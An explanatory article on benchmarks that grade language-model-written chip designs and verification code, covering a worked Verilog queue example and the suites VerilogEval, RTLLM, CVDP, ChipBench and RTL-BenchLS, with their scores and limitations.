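# Benchmarks of AI-Written Chip Designs and Verification Code, and What Their Scores Say About Real Engineering

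## How chips are designed and what counts as a correct design

Benchmarks of AI-written hardware code are sets of chip-design tasks with automatic graders. They measure how often a large language model writes a correct description of a digital circuit, or correct code for checking one. The models write mostly in Verilog and SystemVerilog, which engineers use for the same two jobs. The circuit description, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies what a circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. Writing RTL is called design, and checking whether it does what it should is called verification. Verification can take up to 70% of the development cycle, according to *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, a survey by Liu, Lu and colleagues.

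RTL looks like software, but it describes a circuit whose parts all operate at once rather than in sequence. *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes registers from combinational logic. Registers hold a value and change it only at a clock edge, the moment when a shared timing signal switches. Combinational logic has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. A clock cycle is the time from one edge to the next, and a correct value that arrives a cycle late can do as much harm as a wrong one.

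### A small queue, from specification to layout

Most chips contain queues, which hold data from a sender until the receiver can take it. Unlike a queue in software, a queue on a chip has a fixed size because it occupies a fixed area. Suppose the specification, the description of what the circuit must do, requires a queue with four entries of eight bits each. Values must leave in the order they arrived, with none lost or repeated, and the queue must be empty after a reset, the signal that puts registers into a known starting state.

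Each side of the queue needs a rule for handing data over. Arm's *AMBA AXI-Stream Protocol Specification* (2021) defines a common one, the ready/valid handshake. The sender raises a wire called valid when its data is meaningful, and the receiver raises a wire called ready when it can accept data. A transfer happens only at a clock edge where both are high. Once the sender has raised valid, it must keep valid high and the data unchanged until the transfer. The sender must not wait for ready before raising valid, though the receiver may wait for valid before raising ready. If both could wait, the transfer might never happen. The receiver can stall the sender by lowering ready, which engineers call backpressure.

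Errors can enter before anyone writes RTL. The specification above does not define whether a value that enters in one cycle is available in the next cycle or the one after, so two engineers could both follow it and build different queues. Specifications can also be wrong. In *Automated Formal Verification of a Highly-Configurable Register Generator* (2024), engineers re-checked a design generator that had already gone through an older verification process and found eleven new issues, two of which were mistakes in the specification documents.

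Here is the queue in Verilog:

```verilog
module queue (
  input  wire       clk, reset,
  input  wire       in_valid,  out_ready,
  input  wire [7:0] in_data,
  output wire       in_ready,  out_valid,
  output wire [7:0] out_data
);
  reg [7:0] mem [0:3];   // four entries, eight bits each
  reg [1:0] wr, rd;      // next position to write, to read
  reg [2:0] count;       // entries in use: 0 to 4

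  assign in_ready  = (count != 4);
  assign out_valid = (count != 0);
  assign out_data  = mem[rd];

  wire push = in_valid  && in_ready;
  wire pop  = out_valid && out_ready;

  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) begin
      wr <= 0; rd <= 0; count <= 0;
    end else begin
      if (push) begin mem[wr] <= in_data; wr <= wr + 1; end
      if (pop)  rd <= rd + 1;
      count <= count + push - pop;
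    end
endmodule
```

The `assign` lines are combinational logic. The block that begins with `always @(posedge clk)` updates all the registers together at each clock edge.

The positions `wr` and `rd` need two bits each because the queue has four entries. It is easy to give `count` two bits as well, but it needs three because it takes five values, from 0 to 4. With two bits, the code still compiles, but 3 + 1 wraps around to 0, so the circuit behaves as if the queue were empty when it fills. `out_valid` drops, the four stored values are lost, and `in_ready` stays high, so new data overwrites them.

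Mistakes of this size are common. In *Debugging in the Brave New World of Reconfigurable Hardware*, Ma, Zuo and colleagues (2022) sorted 68 bugs from 19 open designs by cause. The largest group, 12 bugs, came from fitting a value into too few bits. In ten, signals that should have been aligned, such as data and its valid wire, were one or more clock cycles apart. Five were buffer overflows, and five were failures to update a signal, such as a reset that cleared one counter but not its partner.

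Simulation is the usual first check. A testbench, also written in code, drives the design's inputs and compares its outputs with what the specification requires. Suppose the testbench for the queue holds `out_ready` high throughout, as a first draft often would. Each value then leaves one cycle after it arrives, so `count` never goes above 1 and the broken queue behaves the same as the correct one, however many values the test sends. The bug appears only when the receiver stalls long enough for four values to pile up.

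Coverage, the share of a design that the tests exercised, may not reveal the gap. If the sender pauses occasionally, the same testbench runs every line of the queue and takes both branches of every `if`, so line and branch coverage reach 100%. A situation such as "the queue is full" would show up as untested only if somebody had included it in the test plan.

An assertion attacks the problem from another side. It is a statement about a circuit's behaviour over time that a tool can check. The handshake rule for the queue's output becomes:

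```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  out_valid && !out_ready |=> out_valid && $stable(out_data));
```

If the output is valid but the receiver is not ready, the output must still be valid in the next cycle, with the same data. The two-bit counter breaks this rule as soon as the queue fills during a stall. In simulation, the assertion catches this only if a test causes the stall. *Verifying High-Level Latency-Insensitive Designs with Formal Model Checking* (2021) notes more generally that simulation exposes deadlocks in such interfaces only if the tests vary when the inputs arrive.

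Formal checking removes that dependence. A formal tool tries to prove that the assertion holds for every sequence of inputs, and if it fails, the tool returns a sequence that breaks it. For the broken queue, that would be four writes in a row with `out_ready` low. One assertion is not enough. ZipCPU's *Building a Skid Buffer for AXI processing* (2019), from a blog on digital design, checks a queue with a single internal entry this way and needs separate rules for holding data during a stall, dropping nothing, and returning to idle afterwards. A proof also rests on assumptions about the inputs. When the blog's author reused the buffer inside a larger design, he realised that its input assumptions could void the larger proof, and he had to turn them into assertions there.

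Such stall bugs appear in widely copied code. ZipCPU's *The most common AXI mistake* (2019) traces one to an extra condition. The circuit stores a value only if valid, ready and a third signal are all high, but the sender moves on whenever valid and ready are high, so the value is lost if the third signal is low. The fix is to keep ready low whenever the third signal is low, and to add an assertion that checks this. ZipCPU (2021) describes a sample bus interface from the chip vendor Xilinx that accepted a new read request while an earlier response was still waiting. Under backpressure it dropped requests, which froze the bus and locked up the processor and its debugger. Changing one line let the design pass a formal check.

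Next, synthesis software turns the RTL into logic gates. The gates can behave differently from the simulation, for example where the RTL relies on a register's starting value that the gates do not supply. Engineers look for faults in the translation with formal equivalence checking, in which a tool tries to prove that the two designs behave the same on every input.

A design can fail timing even when its logic is right, because a signal has to get through all the gates between one register and the next within a clock cycle. In the queue above, `in_ready` depends only on `count`, so a stall at the output cannot reach the input in the same cycle. A designer might add `|| out_ready` to the `in_ready` line so that a full queue can accept a value whenever another is leaving. That is functionally correct and moves data a little faster, but the ready signal now has to pass through the queue's logic,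 and in a chain of ten such queues it must cross all ten in one cycle. ZipCPU's designer had this problem with the processor's stall signals when he tried to raise its clock rate. Intel's design handbook for its reconfigurable chips suggests placing a small queue where one ready signal would otherwise have to freeze several data sources at once.

Placement then gives every gate a position on the chip, and routing draws the wires between them. Long wires add delay, so a path that met its deadline after synthesis may now miss it. Engineers check timing and the integrity of the layout again. They compare working designs by power, performance and area (PPA). A queue that passes every functional test may still be too slow or too large to use.

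Tape-out is the step of sending the finished layout to the manufacturer.

### Why errors cost so much

A chip with fixed logic, which engineers call an ASIC, can't be repaired with an update, as most software faults can. If the error matters and no workaround exists, the company has to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, which is known as a respin. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a chip, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Set To Finalize First Custom Chip Design This Year*. OpenAI took nine months from initial design to tape-out for its Jalapeño chip, which it believes is the fastest such project. Another six months for a respin would have lengthened that project by two thirds. Recalls can cost even more. Liu and colleagues cite a reported cost to Intel of about $475 million for the division error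 in its Pentium processor.

Errors are much cheaper to fix on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. ZipCPU's *eMMC Failed. Why?* (2026) describes a storage controller that worked the first time after loading and failed on every later run. One block kept waiting for a signal that would never come, and the reset did not clear that block. Finding and fixing the bug took half a day, using debugging equipment that the author had built years before. He estimates that a respin of an ASIC for the same bug would cost more than $10 million and take another six months to a year. The same controller has a start-up function that passes both simulation and formal proof but still fails on the board. He suspects that he misread the standard, in which case his tests and proofs contain the same misreading as his design.

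### How a benchmark task runs

A benchmark reduces all of this to a short exchange and a verdict. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a suite of 783 problems. The model receives a prompt, which for the queue would be the specification, along with any files it needs, and returns RTL. The benchmark then grades the RTL with a test harness, usually a script that drives a simulator and compares outputs. The model does not receive the harness or the reference design, which is the solution treated as correct. A testbench, unlike the harness, is part of the task, and the model may receive one or have to write one. Code either passes or fails, with no credit for a design that is nearly right.

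Before using a problem, Pinckney and colleagues checked that its harness passed the reference design and failed the unfinished starting files. Of 1,313 draft problems, 78 did not meet those conditions. The checks are useful, but a harness that never makes the receiver stall can meet both conditions and still accept a queue with a two-bit counter.

The failures that benchmark papers print look much like an engineer's mistakes. One model wrote a sorting circuit that updated a counter one cycle late in each pass, so sorting N items took N cycles longer than the prompt allowed. Another model's arithmetic unit put the results of operations on 4-bit inputs into an 8-bit output without clearing the upper four bits. This changes the output of some of those operations, because Verilog widens the inputs before inverting them, which sets those bits to ones.

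The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes the harness. To estimate it, evaluators run each problem several times and average. With *N* problems, *n* attempts at each, and *cᵢ* passes on problem *i*:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n}$$

Pinckney and colleagues used five attempts per problem. An average pass@1 of 50% may mean that the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, or that it has a 50% chance of solving each one. An engineer would use those two models differently. A related figure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes.

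### Reliability as three quantities

A project team needs to know more than the pass rate. Engineering reliability here means how often the work is right, how many defects escape the checks, and how many hours people spend reviewing the work.

A design is correct if it does what the circuit is required to do. Pass@1 estimates how often a model's designs are correct, but only as accurately as the test harness separates correct designs from incorrect ones.

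An escape is a defect that gets past every check meant to catch it. The industry already counts escapes roughly. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* counts manufacturing rounds before production for ASIC projects, and non-trivial bugs that reached production for FPGA projects. The number of escapes depends on the checks as much as on the author of the code. Suppose one model writes 100 modules, of which 80 are right, and the checks catch 90% of the faulty ones, so two escape. A weaker model gets only 50 right, but its team's checks catch 98% of the faulty ones, so one escapes. The second team ships the better product but has 49 rejected modules to deal with, against 18 for the first.

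Engineers spend hours reviewing those rejected modules, as well as correct modules that a check wrongly rejects. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) measures how well language models review RTL written by others. Five commercial models each accepted buggy code between zero and four times in 228 evaluations, but models routinely rejected correct code. In one case, a model flagged a multiplication step for losing its upper bits, although Verilog's width rules preserve them. An engineer has to check each mistaken objection, so a model that accepts almost no buggy code can still add to a team's workload.

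## Which benchmark suites exist and what each one tests

Existing suites test four jobs: writing a single module from a description (the focus of the oldest suites), completing or changing code inside an existing project, checking or repairing a design, and taking a specification all the way to a layout. A model's score on one job is weak evidence of how well it does the others. For example, in the first results for *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP), which Pinckney and colleagues published in June 2025, the best model overall passed 48% of the single-turn tasks that required writing a module from a specification and 6% of those that required writing the checking part of a testbench.

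### The four jobs

VerilogEval and RTLLM were still the dominant suites for testing module writing in 2025, according to *Survey and Benchmarking of Large Language Models for RTL Code Generation* (2025). The same survey lists PyHDLEval, which tests module writing in Verilog and in five hardware languages embedded in Python, and ArchXBench, which includes deeper pipelines and whole accelerators. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses more complex modules, some of them from open-source processors, and RealBench also uses real open-source designs. *AIChipBench* (2026) covers agents that design AI accelerators.

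A module on a real chip also has to fit the code around it. RTL-Repo tests this by having the model fill in missing code in about 4,000 samples from multi-file GitHub projects. HWE-Bench has 417 issues from six GitHub repositories for the model to fix. *VHDL-REPOBENCH* (2026) covers repository-level work in VHDL, the other main language for describing hardware. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines module tasks with tasks that span whole projects.

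*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) divides verification into three tasks: producing inputs that exercise a design (stimulus), writing a full testbench that also judges the outputs, and building a reusable verification environment. Coverage and simulator output are enough to grade stimulus. A full testbench also needs correct timing and a reliable prediction of the correct output, so a good stimulus score does not show that a model can write one. LLM4DV tests only stimulus, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reach close to 100% coverage on it by mid-2025. CVDP has separate categories for stimulus, output checkers and assertions. *DVBench* (2026) tests agents that build environments in UVM, the chip industry's standard framework for SystemVerilog testbenches, and records the coverage their tests reach and the share of planted faults they catch. FIXME is another verification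 suite.

A few suites go as far as producing a layout, including Build-A-Chip-Bench and the suite that *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) introduced for digital and analog circuits.

| Job | Suite | Size | Origin of tasks | What the model receives | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a module | VerilogEval v2 | 156 problems | HDLBits practice exercises | A short description | Simulation against a reference design |
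| Write a module | RTLLM v2 | 50 designs | Common circuits, such as arithmetic and memory blocks | A description | Simulation with the suite's testbench |
| Write a module | ChipBench, generation | 44 modules | Open-source processors and coding-practice sites | A hand-written description, plus the source of any submodules | Simulation against a reference design |
| Write, complete or debug a module | RTL-BenchLS, module tasks | 16,578 tasks | Open-source repositories and four public datasets | A specification, incomplete or faulty code, or finished code to summarise and rebuild | Formal equivalence checking or an existing testbench |
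| Design, verification and comprehension | CVDP, single-turn | 617 problems | About 35 engineers wrote them | One prompt with the relevant files | Hidden harness; text comparison or a judge model for comprehension |
| Design and verification | CVDP, for agents | 166 problems | The same engineers | A small repository and tools | Hidden harness |
| Work in a project | CVDP 1.1.0 additions | 100 tasks | More than 40 open-source repositories | A large repository | Hidden harness |
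| Work in a project | RTL-BenchLS, project tasks | 2,273 tasks | 72 open-source projects | Project files with a specification, a gap or a fault | Testbenches and formal checks of submodules |
| Debug a module | ChipBench, debugging | 89 cases | Faults that the authors planted in correct modules | A description and faulty code, with or without a simulation trace | Simulation against a reference design |
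| Predict a module's behaviour | ChipBench, reference models | 132 cases | The 44 ChipBench modules, in three languages | A description | Comparison with the reference design on random inputs |
| Specification to layout | IC-Atlas | 24 digital and 9 analog tasks | Specifications of complete circuits | A specification | Functional tests, physical checks and analysis of the finished layout |

### How VerilogEval and RTLLM began

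VerilogEval, which NVIDIA researchers released in 2023, is based on HDLBits, a website where students practise Verilog on small exercises. The first version tested code completion, in which the model continues a module from its header and a description. The second version kept completion and added a specification-to-RTL format, so papers often report two VerilogEval scores for one model.

RTLLM, from Zhiyao Xie's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, began with 30 designs in four categories: arithmetic, control, memory and miscellaneous. Its second version has 50.

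Both suites consist of small designs. Yu and colleagues found that the reference solutions average 16 lines in VerilogEval v2 and 46 in RTLLM v2. The four-entry queue in the previous section takes 24 lines, so the average VerilogEval solution is shorter than a circuit an engineer might write in a few minutes. No VerilogEval module contains another module. Models passed about 90% of VerilogEval and 96% of RTLLM by September 2025, and much of the later work on benchmarks responds to those scores.

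People who had worked on earlier suites made several of the successors. Nathaniel Pinckney helped create both VerilogEval and CVDP, and Shang Liu and Zhiyao Xie worked on both RTLLM and RTL-BenchLS.

### CVDP

Software benchmarks such as SWE-bench take their tasks from bug reports and fixes in well-maintained open-source projects. Pinckney and colleagues did not find enough hardware repositories of that quality, and companies keep much of their design knowledge private. The team therefore had about 35 hardware engineers, each with more than four years of Verilog and verification experience, write problems from scratch. The engineers labeled problems as easy, medium or hard. Reviewers with doctorates in hardware design or experience managing engineers checked each problem.

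The 783 problems left after filtering fall into 13 categories. In nine, the model writes code, and the other four test whether it understands code. For 617 problems, the model gets everything in one prompt and answers once. The other 166 are for agents, which are language models that edit files and run tools over many steps. Each agent works in an isolated container with a small repository and can run a simulator there before submitting.

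Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score in June 2025, and its pass@1 varied widely between categories:

| Task | Single-turn problems | Agent problems | Pass@1, single-turn | Pass@1, agent problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a partly written module | 94 | 0 | 34% | – |
| Write RTL from a specification | 78 | 37 | 48% | 49% |
| Modify existing RTL | 56 | 26 | 45% | 42% |
| Build a design out of existing modules | 0 | 26 | – | 24% |
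| Improve RTL (style errors, area, speed) | 41 | 0 | 44% | – |
| Write testbench stimulus | 68 | 18 | 25% | 7% |
| Write testbench checkers | 53 | 18 | 6% | 0% |
| Write assertions | 68 | 30 | 19% | 19% |
| Find and fix bugs | 36 | 11 | 53% | 53% |
| Match code with a specification or test plan | 63 | 0 | – | – |
| Answer questions about code | 60 | 0 | – | – |

About a third of the problems (255 of 783) involve stimulus, checkers or assertions. This gives verification a large weight in the overall score, which is reasonable given how much of a project's time verification takes. Leaving those categories out therefore raises a model's average considerably.

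Each task in the original CVDP gives the model only the files it needs, which Pinckney and colleagues call an oracle context. Prompts and files together average roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens (word fragments) in the single-turn categories and 2,000 to 7,500 in the agent categories, and the longest is 28,500. The suite therefore doesn't test whether a model can find the relevant files, as an engineer joining a real project must. Pinckney and colleagues list this as a limitation, and they also note that the suite has no tasks from the beginning or end of a chip project.

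Most CVDP harnesses use cocotb, a Python framework for testing circuits. Free tools can run the harnesses for RTL writing and debugging, but the stimulus, checker and assertion categories need Xcelium, a commercial simulator from Cadence. Research groups without a licence tend to report results for only the other categories, often still under the name "CVDP".

Anyone can download the problems, but NVIDIA omits the reference solutions from the public release to keep them out of training data. *GateTruth* (2026) points out that this leaves outside auditors without a correct design in which to plant faults and check whether the harness detects them.

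The four comprehension categories are scored differently. When the model has to match code with a specification or test plan, its score is the overlap between its answer and the expected text. When it has to answer questions about code, another language model grades the answers. In 2025, models scored between 68% and 89% on these questions, with little difference between old and new models. Pinckney and colleagues concluded that the questions were too easy.

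#### The results of June 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 34% of the single-turn code-generation problems, GPT-4.1 passed 29% and Llama 3.1 405B passed 23%. Llama had passed 57% of the specification-to-RTL problems in VerilogEval v2. Nobody had yet published a general-purpose open agent for hardware design, so Pinckney and colleagues converted the agent problems into single prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 29% of the converted problems, and GPT-4.1 passed 21%.

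Models did worst at writing verification code, although it uses the same language as the designs. Their testbenches often failed to compile. Pinckney and colleagues suspect the cause is coding style because, unlike RTL, a testbench is a sequence of steps.

These figures are now a historical baseline. They are for models from the first half of 2025, tested without tools and with one attempt at each problem.

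#### Version 1.1.0 and the newest scores

CVDP 1.1.0 came out on June 8, 2026. According to the Silicon Integration Initiative (Si2), a non-profit that develops shared standards for chip-design companies, it adds 100 larger problems from more than 40 open-source repositories, with bugs placed by hand. It also moves to a newer version of cocotb, which should let more simulators run the harnesses, and includes a setup for testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

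The new problems remove much of the help that oracle contexts gave. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) ran a set of 75 that CVDP labels "agentic-heavy". The median repository has 52 RTL files and about 17,000 lines of code, and the task does not list the files to edit. Turing's *Benchmarking RTL Agents with 1,500+ Real-World Verilog Tasks for NVIDIA’s CVDP*, by the contractor that worked on the dataset, describes a similar "heavy" tier. Of the 75 tasks, 56 are debugging and only six involve writing RTL from a specification, although Si2 describes the additions as a test of how well agents create RTL from a high-level description. A high score on this set is mainly evidence that an agent can find and fix planted bugs in a large codebase.

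ChipArc is an agent system in which a language model proposes code and a separate program runs the benchmark's harness on each proposal. The program keeps a proposal only if it does better than the last one, and passes limited feedback to the model. With Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, ChipArc solved 89 of 92 agent problems in two runs and 88 in a third. In single runs, it solved 286 of 302 single-turn problems and 73 of the 75 heavy ones.

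The 286 of 302, or 95%, is not directly comparable with the 34% of June 2025, because the 302 problems exclude the three verification categories, where scores had been lowest. On the remaining five categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 results come to about 43%. Kimi K3's first drafts, written before any feedback from the harness, passed 182 of the 302, or 60%. On this comparison, newer models account for a gain of perhaps 17 points, and repeated repair using the grader's feedback accounts for another 34. Both gains are approximate because the two teams used different prompts and slightly different versions of the problem set.

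NVIDIA has published results that include verification. Its ACE-RTL agent also generates code, runs checks and revises. With NVIDIA's own model Nemotron 3 Ultra, the agent averaged 97.1% over all nine code-generation categories, against 95.2% with Kimi K2.6 and 92.1% with GLM 5.2. In a separate comparison, the three models passed between 44% and 69% of the tasks on their own and between 94% and 100% with the agent. NVIDIA made the benchmark, the agent and the highest-scoring model, so an outside replication would matter more than the exact decimals.

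Smaller systems score much lower on the same suite. *RTL-Interact* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use chip-design tools, and the model reached a pass@1 of 48.7% and a pass@5 of 68.9%. *Kolpona* (2026) reached 61.5% with several agents that vote on an answer. It also raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score without tools from 9.0% to 17.3% by editing individual neurons instead of retraining the model.

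In the second half of 2026, CVDP scores ranged from 9% to 97% depending on the model, the categories, the version and the amount of feedback, so a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone what produced it.

High scores from agents leave little room to tell the best systems apart. In October 2026, NVIDIA released a new, harder chip-design benchmark with the startup ChipAgents. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

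### The coalition that now extends CVDP

Si2 has adopted CVDP for its LLM Benchmarking Coalition, which NVIDIA joined as a founding member. The coalition's 31 members include chip companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and Samsung; the design-software vendors Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys; Google, Meta and Microsoft; and a dozen universities. Pinckney is its first chair, and Ramesh Narayanaswamy of Synopsys is vice chair.

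The members plan to add problem categories and design domains, refine the metrics, and publish interpretations of the results. At one Si2 workshop, they discussed extending CVDP to VHDL and synthesis, as well as benchmarks that go beyond RTL.

The coalition's main product so far is LBC-bench, a public leaderboard that opened on July 21, 2026. Anyone can submit results for a model or an agent (Berke, 2026, *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard*). Visitors can filter results by category and dataset release, and inspect how each submission was run. Badges mark open-source submissions and independently verified ones.

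The verification badge deserves more attention than the rank. Several members sell the models or design agents that the leaderboard compares, and the chair co-created the benchmark. This is normal for an industry standard, and few other people have the expertise, but a result that a vendor submits for its own product is still the vendor's claim until someone else reproduces it. The release filter also matters because version 1.1.0 contains repository tasks that the original does not.

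### ChipBench

Yu and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and Columbia University published ChipBench in February 2026. They argued that older suites overstated what models could do on industrial code and ignored debugging and writing reference models, on which engineers spend much of their time. ChipBench tests both, along with the usual module writing.

#### Writing modules

Of the 44 modules, 29 are self-contained. Another six contain submodules, and for these the model receives the submodules' descriptions and source code and writes only the top level. Every model had failed when Yu and colleagues asked for the whole hierarchy. The remaining nine are parts of open-source processors, such as arithmetic units, controllers and branch predictors.

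The average ChipBench solution has 62 lines and synthesizes to about 440 cells (basic gates and storage elements), compared with 31 cells for VerilogEval. Yu and colleagues say that industrial modules typically exceed 10,000 lines, so ChipBench closes only a small part of the gap it was built to address. The harness simulates each answer alongside the reference design on hand-picked cases and more than 1,000 random inputs, and any mismatch counts as a failure.

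The best single models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, each had a pass@1 of 30.74%. MAGE, a multi-agent system that had exceeded 95% on VerilogEval, reached 37.41%. No model solved more than 22.22% of the processor parts.

ChipBench has too few tasks to justify the decimals in its scores. On the processor parts, 22.22% is two tasks out of nine. The headline score averages the three group percentages equally, so a module with submodules counts five times as much as a self-contained one. Solving one more module with submodules adds 5.6 points, so a gap of a few points between two models may reflect a single task. Counted by task, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 15 of 45, or 33%. The total of 45 includes 30 self-contained modules instead of the stated 29, because scores for that group move in steps of one thirtieth, which implies 30 modules. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues also count 45 tasks in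 the released set.

Some of the low scores look suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a pass@1 of 1.11% on module writing, below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet it matched the strongest models on the Python part of the suite. A plausible explanation is that the harness could not parse the format of its Verilog answers, though Yu and colleagues do not discuss this.

#### Debugging

Yu and colleagues created the 89 debugging cases by planting four types of fault in correct modules: a wrong operator, a wrong constant, a value assigned in the wrong clock cycle, and a faulty transition in a state machine (the part of a circuit that steps through a fixed set of states). The model is told that the code has a bug but not where. In a second mode, it also receives a waveform file, which records how every signal changed during simulation and is what an engineer would look at.

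Claude 4.5 Opus repaired 47.45% of the cases on the first attempt, compared with its score of 30.74% for writing modules. Repair should be easier, since the model starts from a design that is almost entirely right. The increments between scores imply only six state-machine bugs, compared with 24 to 30 of each other type, but the average again gives each type equal weight. Waveform files helped some models and hurt others, and Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that most models could not yet interpret them.

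#### Reference models

A reference model is a program, usually in C++ or Python, that predicts what a circuit should output. Verification engineers run it beside the RTL and investigate any disagreement. It differs from a benchmark's reference design, which is RTL. ChipBench has 132 reference-model tasks, covering 44 modules in each of three forms: Python and the C++-based SystemC and CXXRTL.

The harness converts the correct Verilog to C++ and feeds more than 1,000 random inputs to both the C++ program and the Python model. It holds the reset signal for the first 20 cycles and ignores the outputs during them. Without this rule, correct models would fail, because a Verilog simulation can output "unknown" before a reset and Python has no equivalent.

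Yu and colleagues published scores for Python only, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest, at 15.93%. The models scored around 40% on self-contained modules, often higher than their Verilog scores on those modules. Nearly all of them scored zero on modules with submodules and on processor parts. Knowing Python well apparently did not help them track what a more complex circuit does cycle by cycle. This matters particularly for verification, because checking RTL against a wrong reference model would flag errors in correct code and could miss real ones.

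#### Newer results

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues reran ChipBench's module-writing part in late 2026. They dropped two of the 45 tasks, one because its reference and checker disagreed and one because its testbench had a syntax error. ChipArc with Kimi K3 solved 38 of the remaining 43 on average. ACE-RTL, in a cut-down configuration with the same model, solved 34, and MAGE solved 27. With the older DeepSeek V3.2, ChipArc solved about 34. All of these are agent systems, so the fair comparison from February is the 17 of 45 that MAGE solved, not the 15 that a single model solved in one attempt. ChipArc's controller also used the hidden checker's results to rank its candidates. Even so, most of the room for improvement on this part of ChipBench was gone within the year.

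### RTL-BenchLS

Someone usually has to write a description and a testbench for every task, which limits the size of a suite. CVDP needed about 35 engineers for 783 problems. RTL-BenchLS, also from 2026, has more than 17,000 tasks because Wang, Liu and colleagues designed most of them to need neither a description nor a testbench.

In the round-trip method, the model first reads an existing module and summarises what it does. It then writes the module again from that summary, and a formal equivalence tool compares the new version with the original. Because the original code serves as both the source of the task and the answer key, any module that the tool can handle becomes a usable problem.

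To keep a model from copying the code into its summary, a script rejects summaries that contain Verilog or VHDL. The summary of a module must also be no longer than the code, and the summary for a project-level task must be no more than half as long as the code.

#### Where the 10,000 designs came from

Wang, Liu and colleagues collected 10,028 modules. Of these, 971 come from 25 open-source repositories and reusable designs, including 404 from NVIDIA's open deep-learning accelerator. The other 9,057 come from the public datasets OriGen, AutoVCoder, RTLPP and MG-Verilog. The average module has 63 lines and the longest has 479.

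The selection process removed duplicates and modules that did not compile. Each remaining design had to pass an existing hand-written testbench or be suitable for formal checking. The next step planted faults in the designs and confirmed that the testbench or formal script caught them. CVDP's basic check, which uses the reference and the starting files, does not include this fault test.

For these designs, "verified" means only that a tool can reliably tell a matching copy from a faulty one. Most of the modules have no specification, so nobody has established that they do what their designers wanted. If an original has a bug, a model has to reproduce it to pass.

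Some models may also have had nine tenths of these modules in their training data, because researchers built the four datasets to train models to write Verilog. A model that has memorized a module can rebuild it from a poor summary. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested for this and concluded that the risk was low.

They also prepared proper specifications for 705 modules, to support the ordinary task of writing a module from a description. AI agents checked these specifications against the code, and people then reviewed them. They also collected 72 projects, such as processors and network controllers, and wrote generation tasks for the 50 that had manually created specifications.

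#### What the scores show

The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 74.2% of the ordinary module-writing tasks and 44.0% of the round-trip tasks. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with ordinary specifications to see whether the new modules were harder than those in the older suites. It passed 54.1% of the tasks in the new suite, RTL-BenchLS, compared with 82.1% in VerilogEval and 74.2% in RTLLM.

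Applying the round trip to VerilogEval itself lowered GPT-5.4's score from 82.1% to 64.1%. The score of CodeV-R1, a small model trained specifically to write Verilog, fell from 68.8% to 0.2%. CodeV-R1 could answer the kind of prompt it had trained on, and almost nothing else. This is probably the paper's most useful comparison for someone choosing a specialised model, because engineers' requests rarely look like benchmark prompts. However, a round-trip score doesn't measure summarising or coding skill on its own, because a failure can come from a bad summary or from bad code.

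Whole projects were much harder. The agents had 30 minutes for most projects and an hour for difficult ones, with a limit on the number of steps. Many models completed almost none of the projects in full, so Wang, Liu and colleagues reported partial credit, measured as the share of testbenches and formal submodule checks that the agent's code passed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.7%. An agent can therefore score 20% on RTL-BenchLS projects without finishing any of them.

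## How task difficulty is set and how long it lasts

A model can pass most of a suite of short exercises and almost none of a suite of whole projects, so a percentage means little until the reader knows how hard the tasks were. Benchmark authors have set difficulty using their own judgement, the size of the code, a planned progression of designs, the origin of the tasks, or how often current models fail. These measures often give different results. They also go out of date, because tasks that one year's models fail may be routine for the next year's agents.

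### The authors' judgement

VeriGen, an early project that trained a model to write Verilog, tested it on 17 problems labeled basic, intermediate or advanced. Each group has only about six problems, so a single problem moves a group's pass rate by roughly 17 points. The set is too small to show whether models fail more often on problems labeled advanced.

The engineers who wrote CVDP's problems labeled each one easy, medium or hard, and reserved the hard ones for agents because they thought them too complex for a model that answers only once. Pinckney and colleagues published no pass rates by label, but they also ran the agent problems, including the hard ones, as single prompts, which allows an indirect check. If the hard label tracked failure closely, models should have done clearly worse on these problems than on the non-agent problems in the same category. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, and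 its pass rates on specification-to-RTL and debugging were almost identical in the two sets. GPT-4.1 dropped from 44% to 31% on specification-to-RTL and from 37% to 24% on code modification, but stayed at 45% on debugging. This is weak evidence either way, because the agent set has only 11 debugging problems and nobody has said how many of them are hard.

A better check would be to split the results by difficulty label, which anyone who runs CVDP can do because the label is in each problem's metadata. Another check would be the time an engineer needs for each task, which Pinckney and colleagues do not report.

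### The size of the code

Line counts are objective and easy to compute, and most papers report them. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025) compares several suites by average length and by a complexity score, which counts the common Verilog keywords (such as `always`, `assign` and `reg`) in each design.

| Suite | Tasks | Average lines | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGen | 17 | 17 | 2.1 |
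| VerilogEval | 158 | 17 | 2.2 |
| RTLLM | 53 | 38 | 6.0 |
| CVDP, code completion only | 94 | 71 | 6.5 |
| NotSoTiny | 1,114 | 118 | 21.9 |
| RealBench | 67 | 192 | 50.9 |

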